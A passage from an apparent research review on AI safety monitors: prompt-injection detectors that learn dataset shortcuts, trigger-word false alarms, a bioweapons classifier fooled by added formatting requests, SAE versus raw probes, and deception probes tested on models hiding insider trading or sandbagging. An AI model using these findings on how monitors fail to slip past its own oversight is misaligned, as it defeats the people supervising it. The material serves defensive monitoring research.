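To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared their coefficients across the different training runs. Let w be a feature's coefficient when the detector trains on everything, and w₋ᵢ its coefficient when dataset i is left out. The ratio w₋ᵢ / w is close to 1 if the dataset made little difference, close to 0 if most of the weight came from it, and negative if the feature now counts in the opposite direction. Heavy dependence on even one dataset is a warning sign, so the retention score takes the smallest ratio:

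r = minimum over all i of (w₋ᵢ / w)

In the main analysis, a feature counts as a shortcut if r is below 0.5. According to the paper, r must lie between 0 and 2, but an appendix reports negative scores. A feature that changes sign counts as a shortcut whether or not r can be negative.

An invented example shows how the score works. Suppose a detector has one yes-or-no feature, which is active when a prompt is laid out like an email, and three training datasets:

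- Dataset A has 1,000 attacks sent by email, and 900 of them have the layout.
- Dataset B has 1,000 harmless questions, and 100 of them have the layout.
- Dataset C has 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, and 100 of each have the layout.

With a single yes-or-no feature and no penalty on large weights, the coefficient in logistic regression is the logarithm of an odds ratio:

w = ln [(attacks with × harmless without) / (attacks without × harmless with)]

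| Training data | Attacks with / without | Harmless with / without | Coefficient | Ratio to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,000 / 500 | 200 / 1,300 | 2.56 | |
| Without A | 100 / 400 | 200 / 1,300 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Without B | 1,000 / 500 | 100 / 400 | 2.08 | 0.81 |
| Without C | 900 / 100 | 100 / 900 | 4.39 | 1.71 |

The retention score is 0.19, so the feature counts as a shortcut. That conclusion is fair because the layout is equally common in attacks and harmless prompts in dataset C, the only dataset with both classes. The feature's weight comes from how the datasets were put together.

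The last row shows a weakness in the score, which is a minimum and so does not reflect increases in the coefficient. Removing dataset C raises the coefficient by 71 per cent, but if that had been the only large change, the feature would have looked stable.

A low score also doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. A feature for "asks the assistant to reveal its password" would get most of its weight from Mosscap and score low, although asking for the password is what makes those prompts attacks. A spurious cue can score close to 1 if it appears in many datasets, because the others keep its weight up when any one is removed.

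### Fourteen shortcuts among the top fifty

Fomin distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. A pure dataset shortcut, such as the email formatting in the Enron data, marks a particular source. A context-dependent shortcut is active in many datasets, but its link to the label depends on which datasets are included. The layout feature in the example is context-dependent. It is active in 67 per cent of all attacks and 13 per cent of harmless prompts, so anyone who checked only those rates would take it for a good sign of an attack.

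The study applied both checks to the 50 SAE features with the largest coefficients in the Llama detector. The firing ratio in the table is the share of attacks that activate a feature divided by the share of harmless prompts that do.

| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Retention below 0.5 (shortcut) | 8 | 6 |
| Retention 0.5 or more (stable) | 13 | 23 |

Fourteen of the 50 features were shortcuts. Six of these did not have low firing ratios, and one of the six kept only 3 per cent of its coefficient when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. An auditor who flagged every feature with a low firing ratio would have missed all six and flagged 21 features, 13 of them stable. Most of the shortcuts depended on datasets that contain only attacks. Six depended on Mosscap and three on LLMail, a set of attacks sent by email.

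These counts depend heavily on the cut-offs. If a feature must lose 70 per cent of its coefficient to count as a shortcut, 14 per cent of the top 50 features qualify. If losing 30 per cent is enough, 56 per cent do. The number with healthy-looking firing ratios varies even more, from 11 with a cut-off of 1.0 to six with 1.5 and one with 2.0. The 1.5 cut-off also groups features that are active mainly in harmless prompts with features that are equally active in both classes, because both kinds have ratios below 1.5. The table is good evidence that some influential features depend on single datasets, but weak evidence of exactly how many do.

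### Switching the shortcuts off

When Fomin switched off these 14 features, the detector did no better overall on new datasets. AUC fell by 0.1 point, from 0.867 to 0.866. Results on one dataset improved by 2.8 points and on another got worse by 2.4. If the features were responsible for the poor results on new datasets, removing them should have raised AUC, so the paper does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

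It offers redundancy as the explanation, because other features can make up for the ones removed, as related illnesses could in the pneumonia model. A dataset's style can affect vocabulary, layout, length and punctuation, and an SAE may have many features for each. Gender was evidently less redundant in the biographies of professors and nurses, since removing 55 features was enough there.

The experiment was also limited. It removed only 14 of 131,072 features, chosen from the top 50. The paper's discussion describes the result as pooled AUC, which would cover all the datasets, but its appendix describes an average over the mixed datasets only. If the appendix is right, the measure excludes Mosscap and LLMail, the datasets on which many of the shortcuts depended, and would not show an effect on them.

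A second experiment looked for dataset identity in the raw activations, without going through SAE features. Fomin trained a linear classifier to name the dataset and extracted the 16 directions in activation space that best separated the 17 datasets. Call them u₁ to u₁₆, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Replacing a list of activations h with

h′ = h − (h·u₁)u₁ − … − (h·u₁₆)u₁₆

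deletes everything that lies along those directions. If dataset identity were a separate nuisance, a probe trained on h′ should do better on left-out datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points instead, while deleting 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. On individual datasets the effects were huge and in opposite directions, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent.

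The probable reason is that some directions both identify the dataset and help detect attacks. The original detector had 9.2 per cent of its weight in those 16 directions, compared with the 0.4 per cent expected by chance. InjecAgent is the only dataset in the benchmark whose attacks arrive in the output of a software tool, so a direction that represents tool output identifies the dataset and also helps to describe a real kind of attack. Removing that direction therefore removes information about the attack as well as the dataset. The overlap is partial, and the study presents it as consistent with entanglement, not as proof of it.

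The study tested seven remedies, including deleting the directions. The table shows how each one changed accuracy on left-out datasets. All the tests used Llama-3.1-8B except the last, which used Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
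| The same, in a milder form | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

These changes are in accuracy and the 8.4-point gap on Llama is in AUC, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, none of the remedies comes close to repairing the detector. The small gain on Gemma is the most encouraging result for repairing a monitor feature by feature. Fomin tuned the remedies reasonably but not exhaustively, so better versions may exist.

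The later paper *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) had more success by changing what the probe reads. It added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the reply. This raised AUC on left-out datasets by up to about 4 points, though the method doesn't identify any shortcuts. Surprisingly, asking the model to label the input "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, worked about as well.

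### Trigger words and prompt format

Some cues in attack data are much easier to name than the style of a dataset. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) lists three such cues in the data for training defences: attack phrases such as "ignore instructions", a position late in the prompt, and security-related topics such as checking a user's permissions.

Words are the most studied of these spurious cues. *InjecGuard* (2024) finds them by comparing how often each word occurs in attacks and in harmless prompts. After filtering the list, the researchers had a language model write harmless prompts containing the words. A detector that flags these prompts is probably reacting to vocabulary.

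In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five released detectors on 113 of these harmless prompts, each containing three trigger words, and then removed those words.

| Detector | False alarms with trigger words | False alarms without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
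| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that surface patterns drive the rejections, but the table supports this more for some detectors than for others. Trigger words account for more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard's. They account for less than a fifth of LakeraGuard's and almost none of Deepset's, so most of these two detectors' false alarms must have other causes. A researcher who had not removed the words could easily have blamed them for every false alarm on the list.

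Newer detectors do better on prompts of this kind. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its own model, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of prompts with three trigger words, and Granite wrongly flagged 10.6 per cent. Developers have known about trigger words since at least 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how detectors would handle cues that nobody has identified yet.

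The format of a request can affect a detector as much as its vocabulary. Probes in *False Sense of Security* were more than 98 per cent accurate on the kinds of prompts they were trained on. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95 per cent. But probes trained on one collection of harmful questions recognised only 12 to 43 per cent of the attacks in another collection, AdvBench.

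To see what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each attack while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then reworded the same prompts so that they no longer followed the attacks' phrasing, and the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent correctly. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. When asked directly, the language models themselves could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at least 96 per cent of the time.

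### Finding, explaining and repairing

Showing that a detector uses a cue does not establish that the cue causes a failure, and knowing the cause does not guarantee a fix. Fomin identified 14 features that serve as cues. Switching them off tested whether they caused the failure, and the result was negative. The attempted remedies mostly failed.

All three occur together in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026), which studies probes that detect instructions planted in what AI agents read. The usual training data compares the moment when an agent has just read an attack with other moments in the same conversation. These moments also differ in timing and text length. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from inside the model, had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98.

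For every attack, Kale and Vishwanath then built two harmless cases. The clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the attack, and the look-alike has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. In applications that the probes had seen in training, a typical probe flagged 80 per cent of the clean twins and 98 per cent of the look-alikes. A new probe trained on such cases as harmless examples flagged 17 per cent of the clean twins and 11 per cent of the look-alikes. With a threshold set on normal traffic, it still caught 95 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

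They also added each kind of example separately. Adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57 to 22 per cent, but false alarms on look-alikes fell only from 96 to 89 per cent. Adding look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes to 12 per cent and helped less with twins. Each addition mainly removed the cue it was designed to remove, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than a coefficient that shifts when a dataset is left out.

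The repair worked less well in applications the probes had never seen, where the new probe caught only 58 per cent of attacks written as plain text at the default threshold, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary probe. The repair's advantage over the remedies in *When Benchmarks Lie* is that the researchers could name the cue and write counterexamples to it. To write counterexamples to "looks like Mosscap", researchers would first have to identify every feature of Mosscap that a detector might use.

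Removing a cue can also reduce a detector's false alarms without helping it catch more attacks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) evaluated 15 released detectors on the text that software tools return to AI agents. One of them, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible attack score. When Liu removed the labels that mark each field, PIGuard's false alarms at its default threshold fell from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent, and it caught about as many attacks as before. The labels had therefore caused some of the false alarms. But with a threshold that allowed only 1 per cent false alarms, PIGuard still caught just 3 per cent of the attacks.

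On another benchmark, BIPIA, the same detector caught 95.1 per cent of attacks at that false-alarm rate. Liu searched PIGuard's training data for the reason and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also contained 53 of the 62 attack texts in a third test, but only as short prompts, whereas the test placed them inside tool output. PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the attacks it had seen as short prompts and 55.8 per cent of those it hadn't. The form of the whole input carried over from training, and Liu could tell this from the training data without reading any features.

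### What a reader would have caught

Someone who saw only the features and weights of the detector in *When Benchmarks Lie* would have had some reason to distrust it. The jailbreak that opens as a creative-writing game and asks about energetic materials is in ordinary English, yet the ten features that contribute most to its score include ones for non-English or encoded text, garbled characters and multilingual text. Together, these three add 15.3 to the log-odds, about five times as much as the feature for chemicals and explosives. One of the training datasets consists entirely of multilingual attacks, which would explain why the detector treats foreign text as a sign of danger. Fomin does not discuss these three features, but a careful reader would surely question them.

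The same example shows how little the top ten features may explain. Their contributions add up to 59.7, but the final score is only about 2.2. The constant and all the other features, which a top-ten list leaves out, must therefore subtract about 57.5 in total.

A context-dependent shortcut would be harder to catch. Its name can sound relevant, it can be more active in attacks than in harmless prompts, and its weight doesn't show that one dataset is responsible. The retention score is calculated from extra training runs, so it can't help without them. The held-out test showed that the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on new sources. Reading the features could not have revealed the size of that drop, and could at most have suggested where to look for the failure.

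Reading does have an advantage over the test when every dataset shares a cue. If the word "ignore" marks attacks in all the datasets, a detector that relies on it will do well whichever one is left out, and the word's retention score will be close to 1. A person reading the model can see at once that the word itself is not an attack. The position cue that Kale and Vishwanath found was similarly present in both the training and the test data.

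Fomin proposes improving the explanations of a detector's alarms by multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention, r, so that features that depend on one dataset move down the list. In a trial on 1,000 prompts, this changed which features made the top 20 for 98.1 per cent of the prompts. The demoted features had an average retention of 0.27 and the promoted ones 0.99, but this was bound to happen because the method ranks partly by retention.

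The adjusted list also no longer adds up to the detector's score. It might give a security analyst a more sensible account of an attack, but it would hide features that an auditor needs to see because the detector still uses them. No people evaluated the explanations in the study, so it is unknown whether analysts would trust them or notice more shortcuts with them.

### Whether curves would add anything

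Giving each feature a curve would not by itself stop a detector from learning to recognise its training datasets, because a more flexible model has more ways to fit their quirks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a two-layer neural network had an AUC of 0.841 on left-out datasets, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe. In *False Sense of Security*, a small neural network was about as poor as the linear classifiers at correctly classifying harmless prompts that kept the structure of attacks. Both networks could combine their inputs freely, so neither result shows how well a sum of separate curves would perform.

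Curves could still help an auditor. Suppose a feature for email layout has values near 2 in the harmless Enron emails and near 6 in the LLMail attacks. A curve would show a dip around 2 and a jump before 6, which a straight line would hide. The auditor might then ask what kind of prompt lies on each side of the jump.

The leave-one-dataset-out idea can also be applied to curves. An auditor could fit the model once without each dataset and draw the resulting curves for a feature on the same axes. If the jump before 6 disappeared only when LLMail was left out, the plot would show which dataset was responsible and which range of values it affected, whereas a single coefficient can show only the dataset. Nobody appears to have tried this on a monitor.

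## Detectors of harmful requests built on readable features

A probe on SAE features is easier to audit than a probe on raw activations, but it loses any information the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Some researchers expected readability to make up for this loss, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less room to learn a dataset's quirks and so might work better on unfamiliar prompts. Teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have tested both kinds of probe on harmful content, and the Japanese company Rakuten uses a detector of personal data built on SAE features. Most of this evidence concerns real safety monitors, but nearly all the classifiers model each feature's effect as a straight line rather than a curve.

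### A formatting cue in a bioweapons classifier

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024), from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes classifiers meant to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. The team asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They trained logistic regressions on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set labelled "human". One classifier used raw activations from the model's middle layer, and the other used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of those activations. The team had trained the autoencoders on extra biology text to get more detailed biology features.

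On the synthetic sets, the feature classifier did about as well as the raw-activation classifier, or slightly better, when its input was each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On the human set, the raw-activation classifier did slightly better in a test with Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature classifier had a larger advantage, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90, on a synthetic set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters.

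The researchers then looked at the texts that activated the most important features. One feature counted as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless, but it responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italic headers. It was active in 10 to 15 per cent of the prompts in three synthetic sets, mostly in harmless ones. The classifier had learned a real pattern in its training data, but an attacker can also include formatting instructions in a harmful request.

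To test the cue, the team took 300 harmful prompts from the training data and added each of three formatting requests separately, making 900 altered prompts. The classifier had rated the originals as very likely harmful, but it rated almost all the altered ones as harmless. So did the classifier on raw activations. The team also looked for a cue in the raw classifier by collecting texts that activated its highest-weighted coordinates. These texts suggested polite endings, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", as a possible cue, but adding them changed few verdicts.

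As with the toxic-comment detectors that Wong and colleagues studied, reading the features revealed a flaw that an opaque classifier shared. The test covered only one cue and only prompts from the training set. When Bricken and colleagues deleted the feature for that cue and retrained, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets and stayed about the same on the human set. Removing a cue will lower scores on a test set that shares it, just as correcting the asthma term would lower scores on the hospital data.

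Decision trees in the same study were less accurate than logistic regression but easier to read. A simplified tree used three features, which represented dangerous pathogens, spreading something through the air, and keeping a pathogen viable. A person could check that tree in a minute, whereas a logistic regression may use hundreds of features.

### Whether sparse probes resist spurious cues

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether readable features help detect unfamiliar attacks, and published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a sparse autoencoder would have features for each. A probe limited to a few features would then select the ones for those concepts, while a probe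 that could use every activation might also learn spurious correlations in the data.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, based on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. They made others harmless by adding an instruction, such as one to count the words in the request instead of answering it. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other collections and included jailbreaks and harmless instructions absent from the training data. All the probes used layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

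An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could separate even the training data. Probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The autoencoder caused part of the loss. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations (x′ in the SAE formula) instead of the originals, AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would therefore have thought the loss from using readable features was negligible.

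Smith and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. If it is, the autoencoder may represent those concepts imprecisely, or lack some of them. Spurious cues may also have features as clear as those for the real signal, so limiting a probe to a few features would not favor the real ones. They guess that several of these reasons apply. The last is consistent with Fomin's finding of dataset shortcuts among SAE features.

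The scores don't show one disadvantage the SAE probes had in this comparison. In an early version, one of the best features for separating the two collections responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions and the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the raw probe benefited from a correction that SAE features had prompted. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, except by reading through the data. They gave SAE research a lower priority after this and other negative results, but still recommend SAEs for debugging datasets. An SAE trained on a different model from the monitored one can also be used for this, because the fault is in the data.

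### A detector trained on invented personal data

Rakuten needed to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents, but for privacy reasons it did not want to train a detector on its customers' real data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones, in English and Japanese. The detector screens an AI system's inputs in much the same way as a detector of harmful requests, though it looks for personal data rather than misuse.

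The system runs each message through a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and classifies every token. The SAE probes caught more of the personal data in real messages than any probe on raw activations, and their performance dropped less from synthetic to real messages. However, a conventional approach, fine-tuning the smaller language model DeBERTa for the task, matched them at marking the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when marking half of an item was enough.

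Goodfire also reports an F1 score of 96 per cent for the SAE probe, against 51 per cent for prompting the same Llama model to find the personal data. F1 combines the share of personal data caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The probe's reported cost was 10 to 500 times lower than that of larger models with similar accuracy. Both comparisons show the advantage of a trained probe over a prompted model, but neither tests SAE features against raw activations.

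Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, and Goodfire calls this the first known use of SAEs in a company's language model safeguards. Goodfire has a commercial interest here too, staff of both companies wrote the account, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on Rakuten's private messages. The account describes the features as very interpretable but does not list them or mention any spurious cue. The detector's final stage is a random forest rather than an additive model, so its inputs may be readable, but its score is not a sum of separate curves.

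### What readable features cost across many tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the 113-task study that Peng and colleagues reviewed. Each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline came from a front page. They compared SAE probes with five standard methods applied to raw activations. To avoid choosing winners in hindsight, they picked the method with the best validation score for each task and only then measured it on test data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than when SAE probes weren't an option.

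The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour readable features, by reducing the training data to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. They also did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance because the researchers had translated it.

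Poor labels cannot explain the whole gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic regression on these activations detected the features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best type of autoencoder.

Building a detector on readable features can reduce performance only slightly when a few features match the task well. The toxicity rule in *Qwen-Scope* had an F1 above 0.90 on English text, and adding more features made little difference.

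Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why SAE probes transferred badly. For three tasks, they had the language model o1 rank eight features by relevance and then dropped the least relevant. On two of the tasks, this raised AUC on the altered data by 0.024 and 0.052. The alteration had lowered AUC by much more, so spurious features were not the main problem.

One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. An auditor would have approved this feature, since its description was right and its curve would have risen as expected. The plot would not have shown the French examples that the feature missed.

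### Faults that simpler methods also find

For some of the 113 tasks, the best feature had nothing to do with the task. A feature for strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation, recognised headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78. Another feature, which responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the AI text usually ended in a full stop, while the human text more often ended in a space.

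They then showed that they could have found the cue without an autoencoder. They ran the ordinary logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at the tokens with the highest scores, which were mostly punctuation.

An SAE feature for ungrammatical text also disagreed with many of the labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and those labels often turned out to be wrong. Three language models voting together disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression on raw activations also identified mislabelled sentences, but the single feature was more accurate on the mislabelled examples than a probe with 128 features, which clearly beat logistic regression.

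Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the simpler method. A raw probe gives one score, so the texts it rates highest tend to reveal only its strongest cue. An SAE probe splits the score among features, so an auditor can inspect a weaker cue separately. Bricken and colleagues searched raw coordinates without success, but this doesn't settle which method is better, because they looked at single coordinates and not at the texts with the highest overall scores.

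### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how detectors combine tokens. An SAE feature is zero for most tokens, so its highest value in a prompt shows whether its concept appeared anywhere. The highest value of a coordinate of the raw activations has no such clear meaning. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested this on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Taking the highest value across tokens helped SAE probes but hurt probes on raw activations. The SAE probes were generally better at detecting harassment, violence and invented facts. They were not better at judging the sentiment of film reviews from few examples, where the last token probably holds most of the signal.

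Their recommendation depends on what computation the operator can spare. If the operator can train an autoencoder in advance but can't do extra computation for each message, they suggest SAE probes. For harassment, ten features were enough for competitive results when training data was plentiful. If the operator can do extra computation for each message, they prefer to add a question about the category after the message, much as David and Fomin later did. If the operator can do neither, they recommend an ordinary probe.

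A raw probe can also combine tokens if it learns which ones matter. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes of the form

s = α₁(v·x₁) + α₂(v·x₂) + … + αₙ(v·xₙ)

αₜ = e^(q·xₜ) / (e^(q·x₁) + … + e^(q·xₙ))

where xₜ is the list of activations for token t. Training chooses v, which scores each token, and q, which determines how much each token counts. When every probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of tasks. Letting the SAE probes take the highest value across tokens raised this to 19.6 per cent, in a sample of 60 tasks, but it fell to 8.7 per cent once raw probes could combine tokens too. Tillman and Mossing did not test this kind of raw probe, so part of the advantage they found might also disappear.

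The same doubt applies to a favourable result from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They added up each feature's values over all tokens and converted the total to yes or no. This beat a raw probe on toxicity and jailbreak tasks, but the raw probe used only the last token. Their method would suit an auditor, because the curve for a yes-or-no feature has just two levels, like the one for asthma. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the conflicting results to pooling alone, since the studies also used different features, classifiers and baselines. It calls for a comparison that fixes the model, layer, data and tuning effort.

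The autoencoder's training data also affects how well these detectors work. Adding biology text improved Anthropic's bioweapons classifier on every set except the human one, and adding chat data closed about half of the gap for DeepMind's harmful-intent probes. Goodfire trained its autoencoder on both English and Japanese text, which may have helped its features work in both languages. A developer who uses a public autoencoder cannot choose its training data.

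Evidence is mixed on whether SAE probes are more robust to mislabelled training data than probes on raw activations. They were at Rakuten, where Goodfire deliberately mislabelled part of the training data, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no advantage on average. Tillman and Mossing used moderation labels from experts, so noisy labels are unlikely to explain their favourable results.

The studies also tested different changes between training and use:

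| Detector's task | Change in the data | Better on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons prompts | Other languages and encodings | SAE features |
| Bioweapons prompts | Synthetic to human | Raw activations, slightly |
| Harmful intent | New collections and jailbreaks | Raw activations |
| Personal data | Synthetic to real messages | SAE features |
| Eight general tasks | Translated, altered or harder examples | Raw activations |
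| Harassment and violence | English to other languages | Raw activations |
| Harassment and violence | Single messages and conversations | Little difference |

Neither method is consistently better when the language changes or the data is no longer synthetic. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found some evidence that SAE probes use synthetic data well. They trained spam detectors on a few real examples and many imitations written by a language model. SAE probes kept improving with 10 or 20 times as many examples, while linear probes levelled off. But the bioweapons result on human prompts suggests the opposite.

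Transfer more likely depends on whether the particular features stay active. The "living room" feature failed in French, whereas *Qwen-Scope* found that toxicity features chosen in English worked well in many other languages, especially in the larger of two models. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that new combinations of familiar concepts can also cause errors. In a toy example with three concepts, an autoencoder was trained on the first paired with the second and the second paired with the third. It then failed to reconstruct the first paired with the third, even though it had been given the true values of the concepts during training. A jailbreak that combines a familiar request with a familiar disguise for the first time might cause the same kind of error.

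Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what happens when someone puts the same request in a different format or context. For a linear safety classifier on SAE features, the change in score is

s′ − s = w₁(z₁′ − z₁) + w₂(z₂′ − z₂) + …

where z and z′ are the feature values before and after the change. A feature with a modest weight can therefore do a lot of damage if its value moves far enough. Mei and Ma picked out features that moved strongly and in a consistent direction on some reworded prompts, and measured them on others. On average, these features contributed about twice as much to changes in the score as the features with the largest weights. An auditor who reads only the largest weights, or the steepest curves, could easily overlook them. It would help to mark on each curve where a prompt falls before and after an attacker rewraps it.

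### Probes and the model's own refusals

A raw probe may be a poor standard of comparison. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested whether probes catch harmful prompts that the model would otherwise answer. The researchers built 38 detectors on 15 open models, and none of the detectors used SAE features. The detectors were nearly perfect on familiar data, so the researchers tested them on 2,248 reworded prompts in which harmful requests looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming or resembled jailbreaks.

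They counted a prompt as flagged if the model refused it. The typical model refused 32 per cent of the harmful prompts and 4.5 per cent of the harmless ones. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. One of the detectors, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts.

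| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Classifier that counts words and word pairs | 24% |
| Classifier on a general summary of the text | 33% |

The 44 per cent is less impressive than it looks because the detector mostly follows the model's decision to refuse, which the activations already reflect just before the reply. It will therefore tend to miss the same attacks as the model. Much of the detector's gain came from replies that the researchers' list of refusal phrases had missed. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the list counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

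The linear probe's AUC on the reworded prompts was 0.81, far below the 0.999 in DeepMind's test, so DeepMind's unfamiliar prompts were probably much easier. If the raw probe added nothing to the model's refusals, losing a little accuracy by using SAE features would matter little. But Mishra and colleagues did not test detectors that combine information from all the tokens, as the best SAE probes do. Harmful requests with a persuasive justification were also an exception to their overall results. The models refused only 4.7 per cent of these requests, and most of the detectors on activations caught more, up to 26 per cent at the end of the request.

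## Deception probes and what else they respond to

People can see that a request for help with a bioweapon is harmful by reading it, but they can rarely tell from an AI's statement alone whether it is deceptive, because that depends on what the AI believes and what it is trying to achieve. Researchers therefore look for signs of deception in the AI's activations. Deception probes are safety monitors, so studies of them provide direct evidence about what monitors learn. However, almost all of these probes are linear, and few researchers have examined their features.

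### Training a deception probe

The best-known method comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published it in early 2025 as *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the steps:

1. The researchers take a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
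2. They present it twice as the model's own reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
3. They record the activations for every token of the statement except the last five. The model has then processed "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.
4. They fit a logistic regression that predicts from the activations which instruction the model received.

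The probe scores each token of a reply and averages the scores. The researchers set the threshold by running the probe on harmless everyday replies and choosing a value that only 1 per cent of them exceed.

Because the text is the same under both instructions, the probe can't learn from the statement's vocabulary or truth. But the training data contains no lies that the model chose to tell. The label records which instruction the model was given, so the method works only if being told to deceive affects the activations in much the same way as deciding to deceive.

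The early results suggested that it does. The probe had an AUC above 0.96 in tests where a model hid its insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of them.

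### The wording of the instructions

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUC, the layer for 2.7, the facts for 2.5 and the tokens for 0.6, with the rest unexplained. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0 per cent. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers on Gemma, but the wording of the instructions clearly matters a great deal.

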